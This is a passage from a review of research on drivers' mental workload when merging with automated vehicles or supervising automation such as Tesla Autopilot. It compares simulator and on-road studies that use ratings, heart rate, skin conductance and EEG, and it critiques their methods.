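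The decisions about AVs were more consistent, however. As gaps grew longer, acceptance rose from 5% to 95% over a range of about 0.65 seconds for AVs and 4.2 seconds for human-driven cars. Unni and colleagues suggest that participants were more certain about AVs. But the analysis pooled everybody's decisions, so participants may instead have agreed with each other more about which gaps were acceptable in front of AVs. There were also few gaps between 3 and 6 seconds, which makes the shape of the acceptance curves less reliable.

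A statistical model predicted from brain activity around the start of each turn whether the person was turning in front of an AV or a human-driven car, with 67% accuracy compared with about 50% for guessing. Several areas at the front of the brain were more active when people turned in front of AVs. Unni and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how people weighed their actions, because earlier studies link these areas to such decisions.

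Other researchers use fNIRS over the front of the brain to measure workload, so the same result could mean that AVs took more mental work, although the more consistent decisions suggest they took less. The brain may also have responded to the sight of a yellow car without a driver, especially since only 15% of the cars were AVs. The 67% could be too high, because the model used each reading within a turn as a separate example, and neighbouring readings are very similar. If readings from the same turn were in both the training and test data, the model was tested on readings much like those it was trained on.

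Labeling a car as automated or manually driven doesn't always make a difference. *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes two simulator experiments on narrow passages, where two cars meet and one has to give way. In the first, a message identified the approaching car as automated or manually driven. Participants believed that an experimenter was driving the manual car, but both cars followed the same program.

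Participants' ratings of safety, trust and how well they understood the car did not depend on the label, but were higher when the car yielded and moved sideways to leave them more room. The second experiment recorded whether drivers went first or yielded, and how soon they started to do so. These measures are useful for studying how a car can communicate, but they do not measure workload directly, because a quick decision can be easy or hurried.

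A vehicle's movement also affected drivers outside the simulator. In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario*, Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) had drivers meet a car that only appeared to be automated in a real narrow passage. Whether the car accelerated or slowed down changed drivers' choices and how considerate they thought it was.

Scarì and colleagues' experiment is the best of these for studying how an AV's driving affects people who have no expectations about automation. But its participants could develop expectations about the coloured cars. One said they tended to overtake a car when its colour led them to expect dangerous behaviour. After a few bad merges, green or grey could affect drivers much as a "Self-Driving" label would if self-driving cars had a poor reputation. A driver might then watch an AV closely even in a merge where it behaved well.

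## Workload of the driver inside the automated vehicle

A driver who meets an AV at a merge is busy for a few seconds. The person inside the AV may just watch the road for twenty minutes and then have to choose a response and return their hands and feet to the controls, often within ten seconds. After that, they drive manually.

Averaging workload over the whole ride hides both the boredom and the peaks. Suppose a driver's workload is 10 out of 100 throughout a 20-minute ride, except during two 20-second takeovers, when it is 90. The average is less than 13, so the ride looks far easier than a manual drive at a steady 40. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, quote a remark from 1975 that automation tends to reduce supervisory work to "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror". A questionnaire filled in after the drive,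 such as the AV-TLX, produces a single score that covers both the quiet periods and the takeovers.

Some peaks in workload would exceed any driver's capacity. Heikoop (2017) notes in *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning* that automated vehicles in a platoon may follow each other at intervals of about 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than human reaction time. If the automation fails just as the vehicle ahead brakes, even a driver who is concentrating hard can't respond in time.

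### Lower ratings and freer eyes

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of earlier experiments, nearly all in simulators. It compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, and with "highly automated driving", in which the system steers and controls speed.

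| | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workload rating, 0–100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (12 studies) | 100% | 112% | 261% |

The ratings came from the NASA-TLX or the Rating Scale Mental Effort. Not every study tested all three kinds of driving, so the averages come from partly different experiments. This doesn't explain the large drop, because ratings were lower with automation in all 15 studies that tested both manual and highly automated driving. In those studies, the average was about 47 for manual driving and about 23 for highly automated driving.

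The average of 22.7 is harder to interpret because it mixes Level 2 supervision with rides in which the person was closer to a passenger. The review counted any system that controlled both steering and speed as highly automated, whether people had to watch the road or could do something else. Six of the 16 results in the average also come from experiments by the same two researchers, Young and Stanton. Those six averaged about 15, compared with 27 for the other ten.

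One small study, in which people completed more than five times as many tasks with automation, pulls up the figure of 261% for display tasks. The median of the nine studies with highly automated driving is about 210%. People who steer by hand have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for a display. Automation removes this limit even if it frees no mental capacity.

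Tasks that don't require looking are a better test of mental capacity, and de Winter and colleagues found no significant differences between manual and automated driving on such tasks. In one experiment, 49 people played Twenty Questions about equally well in both conditions. There were few such studies, so they could have missed a small benefit of automation. Still, the results suggest that much of the improvement on display tasks came from drivers being free to look away from the road.

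Later research has paid more attention to what people do while the software drives. The review by Coyne and colleagues found that non-driving tasks raise heart rate and skin conductance. An average workload score such as 22.7 is therefore a poor guide to the workload of someone in a Level 3 car who is answering emails, a task that may take more thought than driving would have.

### Underload and fatigue

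A low workload rating can mean that supervising the automation is easy or that the driver has stopped supervising. In a 1999 platooning experiment included in the 2014 review, drivers rated their effort with automation at 11 out of 100. When another car cut in 0.1 metres ahead of them, half of the 20 drivers did not brake. They may have trusted the automation to deal with it, or they may not have been following the traffic closely enough to react, and the rating would be low in either case.

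In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) distinguish two reasons why a supervising driver's attention might fade. One is fatigue, which builds up during a long ride, and the other is underload, which can begin within minutes. Underload can reduce attention because people put less effort into an undemanding task or because, according to malleable attentional resource theory, their capacity shrinks.

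In a study that looked for underload, 20 people drove a fixed-base simulator in six sessions of five to six minutes, half of them with partial automation. Participants pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone among low ones. EEG electrodes recorded the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical response that appears about 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone and is larger when the tone receives more attention.

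With automation, participants rated mental demand lower, and their P3 brain responses to the tones were smaller. If automation had simply freed capacity, they should have had more attention for the tones. Solís-Marcos and colleagues conclude that people invested less attention overall. But researchers have also used a smaller P3 response to an added task as a sign that the main task takes up more capacity. Participants knew that the automation was not fully reliable and that the car might drift slightly out of its lane, so watching it may have taken more attention than steering. The lower ratings favour the first explanation, underload, but the P3 responses alone fit both.

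Response times are ambiguous for the same reason. In one experiment described in the 2014 review, 25 participants took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds when driving manually. Many complained of drowsiness, although each automated session lasted only about ten minutes. In other experiments, participants responded faster with automation. A driver supervising the automation has more spare capacity to respond to a signal but may be too sleepy to use it.

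Longer rides can also widen the workload gap between manual and automated driving without making supervision any easier. In another experiment in the review, workload ratings were the same for both after 10 minutes but much lower for automated driving after 50. The ratings for automated driving had stayed about the same, while those for manual driving had risen.

It is hard to tell low workload from drowsiness by heart rate. In one experiment, heart rate averaged 82 beats per minute in manual driving and 76 with automation, but everyone drove manually first, so some of the drop may come from getting used to the laboratory. Moving the wheel and pedals can also raise heart rate, and drowsiness can lower it. In a truck simulator, heart rate was slightly higher with automation, though not significantly. De Winter and colleagues call the evidence on heart rate "rather frail". In the platooning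 experiment, average heart rate even fell by 1.5 beats per minute when the other car cut in.

### Supervising compared with a task on a screen

In *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*, Radhakrishnan, Merat and colleagues (2022) compared the workload of watching the road with that of doing another task. They divided 32 drivers into two groups in a moving-base simulator and analysed data from 13 in each. During automated driving, one group watched the road, as at Level 2. The other, as at Level 3, searched a touchscreen grid of 16 arrows for the one pointing up.

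Each person did two drives of about 18 minutes, alternating between automated and manual stretches. At 40 miles per hour, the AV followed another car at a gap of 0.5 seconds (about 9 metres) in one drive and 1.5 seconds (about 27 metres) in the other. Drivers rated their workload aloud from 1 to 10 during each stretch and ten seconds after each takeover. Sensors recorded heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and skin conductance responses.

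| Comparison | Bodily signals | Workload ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with a short or long gap | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Arrow task or watching the road | All four indicated more load with the arrow task | No significant difference |
| Watching the road or driving manually | Only breathing differed, and was faster in manual driving | No significant difference |
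| Arrow task or driving manually | All four indicated more load with the arrow task | No significant difference |
| Taking over with a short or long gap | Skin conductance responses somewhat more frequent with the short gap (p = 0.056) | Higher with the short gap (p = 0.033) |

The people who watched the road were nine years older on average, which weakens the comparison between groups. But the arrow group's signals also indicated more load during the arrow task than when the same people drove manually, and age can't explain that difference. Reaching for the screen probably can't explain it either, because driving involves movement too. Excitement might have contributed, since participants were promised an extra £5 if they beat a target score.

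The ratings showed none of this. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that drivers underestimated how hard the arrow task was. Some drivers may instead have rated only the work of driving, because the prompt just asked them to rate their "workload". With usable ratings from only 20 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

The small sample also means that the lack of a significant difference between watching and manual driving doesn't show that they take equal work, although a road study by Lohani and colleagues likewise found no difference in heart rate variability. Both results fit poorly with the large drop in workload in the 2014 review. This may be partly because these drivers had to keep watching the road, while some of those in the review did not. Following a car at a steady speed is also easy to do manually, so automation has little workload to remove.

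### The seconds after a takeover request

The short gap did not measurably affect workload while people watched the AV maintain it, but workload ratings were higher once they had to take over. A driver who takes control 9 metres behind another car has to adjust speed quickly and precisely. The car ahead had been just as close before the request, but the software had been responsible for keeping a safe distance. The higher ratings could also reflect fear of a collision. There are no heart measures to check this against, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues considered their takeover recordings of 15 to 20 seconds too short to analyse them.

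Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, tracked drivers' physiological signals second by second during takeovers. In a fixed-base simulator, 102 students each experienced eight takeovers, with hazards such as cyclists, roadworks or a sensor failure on a curve. The researchers analysed 683 of the 816 takeovers, excluding the rest because of technical problems and motion sickness. For about 90 seconds before each takeover, participants did a visual 1-back or 2-back task on a tablet. An alert then gave them 4 or 7 seconds' warning. There was either no oncoming traffic or 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre.

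| Signal | Difference between conditions | Time after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks | Fewer with 4 seconds' warning | 2–4 s |
| Skin conductance responses | Larger with 4 seconds' warning | 5–9 s |
| Heart rate | Increases more common in heavy traffic | About 12–27 s |

People tend to blink less when they have to take in a lot of visual information quickly, so fewer blinks are a plausible sign of time pressure. The skin conductance result is harder to interpret. With 4 seconds' warning, the difference appeared only once drivers had reached the hazard, so it may partly be a reaction to the hazard. Du and colleagues interpret it as stress because larger responses went with more negative facial expressions, but the strongest of these correlations was −0.16, so expressions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in these responses.

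Heart rate rose by at least 2 beats per minute in 48% of takeovers in heavy traffic and 38% in light traffic. Du and colleagues suggest that these drivers were blocking out excess information, based on an older theory that links a faster heart rate to rejecting sensory information. This explanation is speculative. The average change in heart rate did not differ significantly between heavy and light traffic. The test comparing the percentages also treated each driver's takeovers as independent, which may have made the difference look more certain than it was.

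Drivers rated how well they had handled each takeover, but not how much work it took. Their ratings were almost unrelated to their skin conductance. A short warning clearly increases task demand and probably increased workload, but the study can't show how much of the bodily response came from thinking rather than alarm.

Neither experiment found that the task before the alert affected workload signals after it. In Du and colleagues' study, the 2-back task had lowered heart rate variability and kept people's eyes off the road more than the 1-back task, but these differences did not persist during the takeover. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that their similar result may have occurred because taking over is so demanding that it masks any earlier difference, or because people had enough time to stop doing the task first. Under either explanation, the task could still be harmful, because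 someone who has looked at the road less may know less about the traffic without feeling a higher workload.

### Less effort but more frustration

De Winter and colleagues (2016) tested automation that needed help about once every three minutes. They ran one experiment with 24 people in a desktop simulator and another with 27 people in a fixed-base simulator built around a real car. Each person drove through city streets four times, with a different amount of automation each time, and pressed a button whenever a diamond on the screen turned into a triangle.

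Automation generally lowered ratings of effort and physical demand, and people responded faster to the triangles. But in the first experiment, systems that controlled both steering and speed were significantly more frustrating than manual driving. In the second, full automation was significantly more frustrating than automated steering alone, but not significantly more so than manual driving.

The overall NASA-TLX score can hide such opposite changes. The 2014 review includes the same two experiments. In the first, the average score was 32 for manual driving and 31 for full automation, so someone who saw only these averages would conclude that automation made almost no difference. In the second, the score fell from 43 to 31, but only the manual drive required changing gears by hand, so some of that drop may not be due to automation.

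Participants may have been frustrated for reasons other than mental work. In the first experiment, 14 of the 24 participants commented negatively on full automation, saying for example that they distrusted it or found it irritating. Participants also couldn't switch the automation off themselves. Being unable to intervene can be annoying even if it leaves the driver nothing to think about, and drivers might be less frustrated with a system they can override.

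The lower effort ratings don't show that drivers supervised the automation well, because a driver who doesn't notice that it has switched off has no extra work to report. Nearly everyone braked or swerved in time when a pedestrian walked into the road. But when the automation switched off without warning as the car slowed down for a red light, eight of the 24 drivers in the full-automation session ran the light. Four drivers ran a red light in the manual session, where they had more opportunities to do so.

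### Training a computer to recognise workload

If a car could detect high workload from bodily signals, it could adjust its warnings or delay a takeover. Meteier and colleagues had half of their participants count backwards aloud from 3,645 in steps of two during a 20-minute ride. They trained computer programs (classifiers) to recognise this workload from bodily signals. The best classifier was 95% accurate at detecting the counting task, compared with about 50% for guessing.

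The counting raised workload. Average NASA-TLX scores were 46 out of 100 with counting and 39 without, and the difference in mental demand was especially large. But people who say a number every three seconds also breathe differently, and breathing was one of the two signals in the best classifier. The other signal, skin conductance, reached at most 73% by itself when the researchers used data from the whole drive. Meteier and colleagues acknowledge that speaking may have affected the signals. A classifier that has learned to detect speech could label a relaxed chat as high workload and miss a driver silently struggling to follow the traffic.

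The 95% accuracy may also be too high. Each person provided five four-minute recordings, and Meteier and colleagues don't report keeping all five together when they split the data for training and testing. If one person's recordings were used for both, the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising people from the training data, since each person was in only one group. This can't fully explain the result, because accuracy reached 94% when each person provided just one 20-minute recording. However, the researchers also seem to have chosen the most informative features using everyone's data, including the test data, which can inflate accuracy in both cases.

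To find out whether such a classifier recognises the workload that traffic causes, researchers could train it on people doing an added task and test it on others who silently supervise an AV in light and heavy traffic. Takeovers would be a harder test because many last less than 30 seconds. That was the shortest recording Meteier and colleagues tried, and at that length accuracy in detecting the counting task fell to 84%. Participants in their experiment received six takeover requests, for obstacles such as a deer, a frog and a traffic cone and for two false alarms, but the paper does not analyse their bodily responses to these requests.

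## Do simulator results hold on real roads?

A simulator can fall between relative validity (the same ranking as on the road) and absolute validity (the same scores). Suppose a tight gap raises heart rate by 6 beats per minute in both places, but heart rate is always higher on the road. The simulator then reproduces the size of the effect but underestimates heart rate itself, which is enough for comparing an AV with a human driver.

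Researchers also have to check validity for each measure and each task. A simulator might accurately reproduce how heart rate responds to a memory task, but not how looking time responds to a hesitant AV.

### The same memory task in a simulator and on a highway

The best evidence for relative validity comes from n-back tasks. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave drivers spoken 0-back, 1-back and 2-back tasks in a simulator, then used the same procedure on a highway. Son, Mehler and colleagues (2011) summarise the results in *Impact of Cognitive Workload on Physiological Arousal and Performance*. Heart rate rose significantly at every step in the simulator. It also rose at every step on the highway, but the last rise was not significant. Skin conductance levelled off after the 1-back task in the simulator and after the 0-back task on the highway.

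In a formal comparison of simulator and road driving, heart rate met statistical criteria for both relative and absolute validity, although it tended to be higher on the road. The evidence for skin conductance was weaker and supported only relative validity.

The levelling-off may have been due more to the order of the tasks, which always went from easiest to hardest, than to the setting. The MIT team later randomised the order on the road and let drivers recover between tasks. Heart rate and skin conductance then differed between all the difficulty levels.

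Son and colleagues ran a randomised version in a Korean simulator with 30 men, half aged 25–35 and half in their sixties. The table compares the younger half with the 25 young adults whom Mehler and colleagues recorded on an American highway.

| | Simulator (Son and colleagues) | Highway (Mehler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in plain driving (beats per minute) | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| Rise with 0-back | 2.4 | 3.0 |
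| Rise with 2-back | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Skin conductance in plain driving (microsiemens) | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Rise with 0-back | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Rise with 2-back | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The rises in heart rate were close, even though the two studies had different participants, countries and task orders. Skin conductance was almost twice as high on the highway, but different electrodes or a warmer car could explain that as easily as real danger.

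These studies give good support for using heart rate in a simulator to compare levels of a memory task, but much weaker support for using it to compare merges. The extra load in the studies came from a series of spoken digits, which is the same task in a simulator as on the road. The load of a merge comes from the traffic, which a simulator has to imitate.

### The HASTE project

The HASTE project (Human Machine Interface And the Safety of Traffic in Europe) produced much messier results. Its researchers wanted to know how much distraction from in-car systems is too much. They gave drivers a visual task and an auditory task, each at three levels of difficulty, in a fixed-base simulator, a moving-base simulator and a car in real traffic.

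According to Son and colleagues, heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance gave contradictory results in the different settings. These measures mostly failed to distinguish the levels of difficulty, or changed in an unexpected direction. The levels may have been too similar, but that wouldn't explain why the results differed between settings. The visual task can't be the whole explanation either, because the other task used sound, as the n-back task did. The agreement in the MIT studies may therefore depend on details of the task and procedure that nobody has identified.

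Measures of driving have held up better. *Effects of cognitive and visual load in real and simulated driving* (Östlund, Nilsson and colleagues, 2006) compared a Swedish simulator with driving in the field. Visual load worsened lane keeping, while mental load steadied it. The researchers judged the simulator's validity to be very high, except that drivers seemed less stressed and drove faster in the simulator, apparently because the risk was less realistic. This matters at a merge, where a faster driver has less time to decide, so the simulator could raise task demand while lowering stress.

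In *Issues Arising from the HASTE Experiments*, Carsten and Brookhuis (2005) describe a more serious difference. The added tasks sometimes led to an almost total breakdown of driving on real roads but not in the simulators, even though the researchers had limited the added load on the road for safety.

Carsten and Brookhuis think the simulators lacked situations in which drivers had to work hard to interpret what was happening. Their example is a zebra crossing in Helsinki. A driver who sees a pedestrian waiting can slow down, or speed up hoping the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian walks anyway, the driver has to change plan in a split second. Drivers handled this kind of interaction badly when they also had a mental task to do. A merge poses much the same problem, with a car in place of the pedestrian.

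Part of the difference may arise because observers rated driving quality on the road but not in the simulators, where some lapses may have gone unrecorded. The explanation also applies better to scripted traffic than to coupled simulators, where the other driver can also change plans.

A simpler scene doesn't necessarily lower workload ratings. In de Waard's comparison with real traffic, effort ratings were higher in the simulator than on the road. In the MIT studies, heart rate tended to be slightly lower in the simulator.

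### Supervising a real car

Road studies of supervising drivers give mixed evidence on whether simulator results hold. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, tested 16 people in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Eight were Tesla owners who had used Autopilot, and eight had never used driving automation. They drove both manually and with Autopilot on the busy Amsterdam ring road, which has many ramps, and on a straight, quiet motorway. For five minutes in each condition, they responded to tones in a detection response task. Because some data were missing, the workload ratings cover only seven of the Tesla owners and the response times only six.

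| | Tesla owners, manual | Tesla owners, Autopilot | New users, manual | New users, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX, ring road | 48 | 24 | 43 | 43 |
| Raw TLX, quiet motorway | 32 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Response time, ring road | 491 ms | 548 ms | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Response time, quiet motorway | 386 ms | 379 ms | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The mismatch between ratings and response times was clearest among Tesla owners on the ring road, who rated their workload half as high with Autopilot as without it but responded 57 milliseconds more slowly. Across both groups and roads, responses were 38 milliseconds slower with Autopilot. The slowing was larger on the ring road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet motorway (13 milliseconds), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

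Stapel and colleagues conclude that attentive monitoring takes more capacity than drivers realise. They reject drowsiness as the cause of the slower responses, and their reasons are fairly strong. Drivers didn't report being sleepier with Autopilot, their responses didn't get slower over time, and the slowing was greatest in busy traffic, where drowsiness is least likely. But the experimenters had repeatedly told participants to stay attentive, and an instructor sat beside them. People using Autopilot when driving alone may monitor less and have more capacity to spare.

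Experience made a large difference to the workload ratings. On the road, Tesla owners reported a drop of 23 points with Autopilot and new users reported hardly any, while people in simulators have reported large drops without any experience of automation. The average drop across everyone on the road was 12.6 points, which is misleadingly close to the 13.5 points that Stapel and colleagues calculate for the Level 2 systems in the 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, which covered mostly simulator studies.

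Stapel and colleagues suspect that new users in a simulator relax because nothing can go wrong. On the road, new users trusted the automation less than Tesla owners did (68% against 85%). If this explanation is right, simulator studies overstate how much automation reduces a beginner's workload. The researchers acknowledge another explanation, which is that the owners, recruited from a Tesla forum, may have rated their workload lower because they liked the car. One of the owners was also the study's safety instructor and had already sat through eight other people's drives.

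Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, in *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, also found slower responses in a Tesla with Autopilot, but interpreted them in the opposite way, concluding that the drivers were under-aroused. Their participants, all new to Level 2 automation, drove 63 miles across Utah either with Autopilot or manually, then drove back in the other mode. They responded to a vibration in 1,068 milliseconds when using Autopilot and 879 milliseconds when driving manually. Among the 12 people with usable heart recordings, heart rate was about 3 beats per minute lower with Autopilot, and heart rate variability was higher. Videos also showed some drivers yawning.

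Both conclusions could be right. Stapel's participants supervised for ten minutes at a time and heard a tone every few seconds. Biondi's drove for most of an hour on a lightly used interstate and felt a vibration every five minutes, or about ten per drive. Responses to such a rare signal measure alertness more than spare capacity. Biondi's drivers also had to report at each vibration whether their mind was wandering, which may have contributed to their slow responses. Their reports did not differ between the two modes, which doesn't fit the underload explanation very well.

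*Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest match between road and simulator results. Nine employees of a car company, all trained drivers who had never used Autopilot, used it to follow another car along British motorways for two drives of about half an hour. Their NASA-TLX scores averaged 19%. The paper lists average scores from other studies of automated driving, which range from 11% to 36% in simulators and from 10% to 43% on roads, so 19% would be unremarkable in either setting. Individual averages ranged from 6% to 45%, so who takes part may matter more than whether the drive is real or simulated. Nobody drove manually, so the study can't show that Autopilot reduced workload.

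Average heart rate fell from 71 beats per minute in the first drive to 66 in the second, with a drop in eight of the nine drivers. The average rating fell from 21% to 16%, although only six drivers gave a lower rating the second time. Heart rate had also fallen over time in two simulator studies by the same group with the same heart monitor. This is a useful case of relative validity, but it confirms only that people get used to an experiment.

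Added tasks had different effects in the simulator and on the road. In one of the simulator studies, looking for red cars raised mental demand. On the road, pressing a button at each bridge barely changed the overall workload rating (19% with the task and 18% without). Drivers caught 88% of the bridges, compared with 95% of the red cars. Heikoop and colleagues suggest that people on a real motorway gave the road priority and put less effort into the added task. If so, the same task may measure spare capacity differently in the two settings, because drivers divide their effort differently.

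Other road studies show that results depend on the system and the user. Stapel and colleagues describe a study by Banks and Stanton in which workload was higher with automation (42%) than without it (27%). Participants were using a prototype for the first time and answering interview questions as they drove. In another comparison, drivers in a real Tesla took back control 1.5 seconds faster than drivers in a simulator, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Only the Tesla drivers had used automation before, so experience could explain their faster takeovers.

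### Bodily signals on real roads

Bodily signals have been less consistent on real roads than the n-back studies suggest. In the 2019 Tesla study, heart measures showed no effect of traffic or automation. This may be because the finger sensor lost contact when drivers changed their grip on the wheel.

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had thirty people drive a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam, with and without driving support. They recorded heart activity with chest electrodes, skin conductance with sensors on the left foot, and pupil size with eye-tracking glasses. The study measured trust and perceived risk, not workload, but it is a good test of what can be detected from these signals in traffic.

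Skin conductance responses were slightly stronger with automation, and one component of heart rate variability suggested that drivers were more relaxed in manual driving. Biondi's heart results suggested the opposite. Differences between the cars may explain this, because the Corolla still needed the driver's help with steering, and drivers overrode it about three times a minute. Heart rate fell as drivers moved from a quiet highway to a busy one and then to a narrow, winding road. Harder driving should have raised it, but the roads always came in that order, so the drivers were probably settling in.

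Hard braking raised skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. Vehicles merging nearby produced no detectable response in any of the three, though there were few such events. Even when drivers indicated that they felt at risk, only skin conductance responded on average, and it didn't respond in at least a quarter of those moments. A computer program trained on all three signals couldn't usefully tell individual risky moments from ordinary driving. Researchers who want to detect the effect of a merge on the road will therefore have to average over many merges, and they will rarely get many similar ones.

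### Ordinary drivers in real traffic

The road study that comes closest to testing a merge with another car took place in Bologna. In *EEG-Based Mental Workload Neurometric*, Di Flumeri, Borghini and colleagues (2018) had 20 male students drive laps of an urban circuit, once during rush hour and once outside it, and analysed data from 16 of the students. A computer program combined theta activity at the front of the head and alpha activity further back into a workload index. On the last lap of each drive, an actor pulled a car into traffic just ahead of the participant.

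The index was higher in rush hour and on the busier road. NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between rush hour and quieter times, perhaps because each rating covered all three laps. The index was higher when the actor's car pulled in than at the same place one lap earlier, but only outside rush hour. Drivers in heavy traffic may already have been watching for such moves.

Di Flumeri and colleagues trained the index's program to distinguish the easy road in quiet traffic from the hard road in rush hour, so it may have learned any difference between the two, including how much drivers moved. They also used some of the training data as the comparison for the staged event. This circularity would tend to exaggerate the index's rise on the easy road in quiet traffic and hide a rise on the hard road in rush hour. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the index also rose on the hard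 road in quiet traffic, a condition absent from the training data.

The 2019 Tesla study also found that drivers on the ring road responded to the tones about 250 milliseconds more slowly during lane changes. This is about as much as the 1-back task slows responses according to ISO's figures, and several times the effect of Autopilot. The drivers made only 45 lane changes during the detection task, some with Autopilot steering, and they pressed the button with a hand that was also on the wheel. Still, the result suggests that the task can detect a brief manoeuvre in real traffic.

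### What a simulator changes when drivers meet an automated vehicle

A driver who encounters an automated vehicle in a simulator faces no physical danger, but also has poorer information about the other car. The table shows whether each simulator feature is likely to raise or lower each measure, compared with a real road. These are predictions based on how the measures work, not findings.

| Simulator feature | Workload ratings | Responses to a detection task | Heart rate and skin conductance | Looking time at the other car |
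|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical danger | Lower, especially for frustration | Faster | Lower | Shorter |
| Weaker cues to speed and distance | Higher | Slower | Slightly higher | Longer |
| Missing or narrow mirrors | Higher | Slower | Uncertain, because head turns disturb the recordings | Longer for each check, but perhaps fewer checks |
| Simulator sickness | Higher | Slower | Higher, mainly through sweating | Shorter if drivers avoid turning their heads |
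| Many merges with the same partner | Lower | Faster | Lower | Shorter |

Some of these effects could cancel out, so a simulator might give a realistic average despite its inaccuracies. For comparing AVs with human drivers, it matters more whether a feature affects both kinds of merge equally.

Because simulators pose no physical danger, they probably underestimate the difference in drivers' heart rate and frustration between encounters with AVs and encounters with human drivers. If an AV brakes abruptly beside a driver on a real ramp, the driver may be frightened, while the same move in a simulator is only puzzling. Simulators might measure the difference in mental demand more accurately, since the driver still has to work out what the AV is doing.

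Weak speed cues could either hide or exaggerate a difference in workload. Drivers may not notice small changes in an AV's speed on a low-resolution display, which would make the AV seem smoother than it is. If they do notice something odd, they may need to look longer to work out what it is. Missing mirrors could also bias the comparison, as in the headset experiment by Scarì and colleagues.

Simulator sickness tends to build up during a session, so randomizing the order of conditions should spread it across them. It can still distort the sample if the people who feel worst drop out, leaving those who find the simulator easiest.

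Repeated merging with the same partner is the hardest feature to defend, because a driver on a motorway normally merges with a stranger once. In the headset experiment, familiarity with the partner probably made merging with a human easier than it would be on a road. Researchers could change partners between merges, or analyse each driver's first few encounters separately. Those first encounters are the most realistic, but drivers are still learning to use the simulator during them.

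In all of these road studies, participants either sat in the automated car or drove among human drivers, so the studies don't test the finding that people look longer at an AV when they merge with it. Applying the simulator result to a motorway requires assuming that the features in the table affect AV and human merges about equally, which is doubtful for at least danger and repetition.

Researchers could use driverless taxis to test this. They could equip ordinary cars with a detection task and an eye tracker, send drivers past the same ramps many times, and compare encounters with the taxis to encounters with human-driven cars. But drivers can usually recognise a driverless taxi by its sensors and markings, so such a study couldn't separate the effect of the taxi's driving from the effect of knowing it is driverless.

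## Why the measures disagree

On the Amsterdam ring road, Tesla owners rated their workload much lower with Autopilot than without it, but responded to tones more slowly. In the Federal Highway Administration's platoon experiment, ratings differed between groups while skin conductance did not. Each mismatch could be explained separately, but mismatches are common enough that some researchers doubt whether the measures share a cause. Testing this requires taking many measures from each person, and enough people to calculate how closely the measures are related.

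### Many measures from 150 people

In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people monitor the surroundings of a simulated unmanned military vehicle. Participants looked for threatening people in a video, watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved, or did both at once. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each of twelve conditions. Sensors recorded heart activity, EEG, blood flow to the brain, oxygen in the frontal cortex and eye movements.

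Many of the measures changed with the task. *Physiological and Subjective Assessment for Training in Emergent Environments* (Matthews and Reinerman-Jones, 2015) reports that average NASA-TLX scores were 16 points higher for the map task than for the video task. The map task also lowered heart rate variability and raised oxygen in the frontal cortex. Doing both tasks raised ratings by another 10 points and shortened fixations.

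But people with high scores on one measure rarely had high scores on another. Slides by Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, list correlations of −0.08 to 0.19 between NASA-TLX scores and the eleven body and eye measures. Even at 0.19, two measures share less than 4% of their variation. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that go up and down together, found five groups, one for each type of sensor, and no general workload factor.

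NASA-TLX scores correlated much more closely (0.61) with distress, which a second questionnaire measured with items on tension, low mood and low confidence. The workload ratings may therefore partly reflect how unpleasant the tasks were. Some of the correlation could also come from how people fill in questionnaires, since someone who tends to mark high numbers will do so on both.

### The pattern in other studies

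*Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) also found separate factors for each type of sensor, but it used the same 150 people, so it is not a replication. Better evidence comes from two other simulations that Matthews and Reinerman-Jones describe, one of a nuclear control room (81 people) and one of drone control (68 people). The table compares them with the unmanned vehicle study.

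| Harder condition | Rise in NASA-TLX | Signals that usually mean more load | Signals that usually mean less load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a gauge, compared with other control-room tasks | 4.9 | Higher frontal oxygen | Lower heart rate, higher alpha, lower beta and gamma |
| Map task, compared with video task | 16.1 | Lower heart rate variability, higher frontal oxygen and theta, higher pupil index | Lower beta |
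| Map and video tasks together, compared with map task | 10.0 | Shorter fixations | None |
| Six drones, compared with two | 16.7 | Higher beta and gamma | Higher heart rate variability |

Ratings rose in every row, but no body signal rose or fell consistently. Heart rate variability, for example, fell with the map task and rose with more drones.

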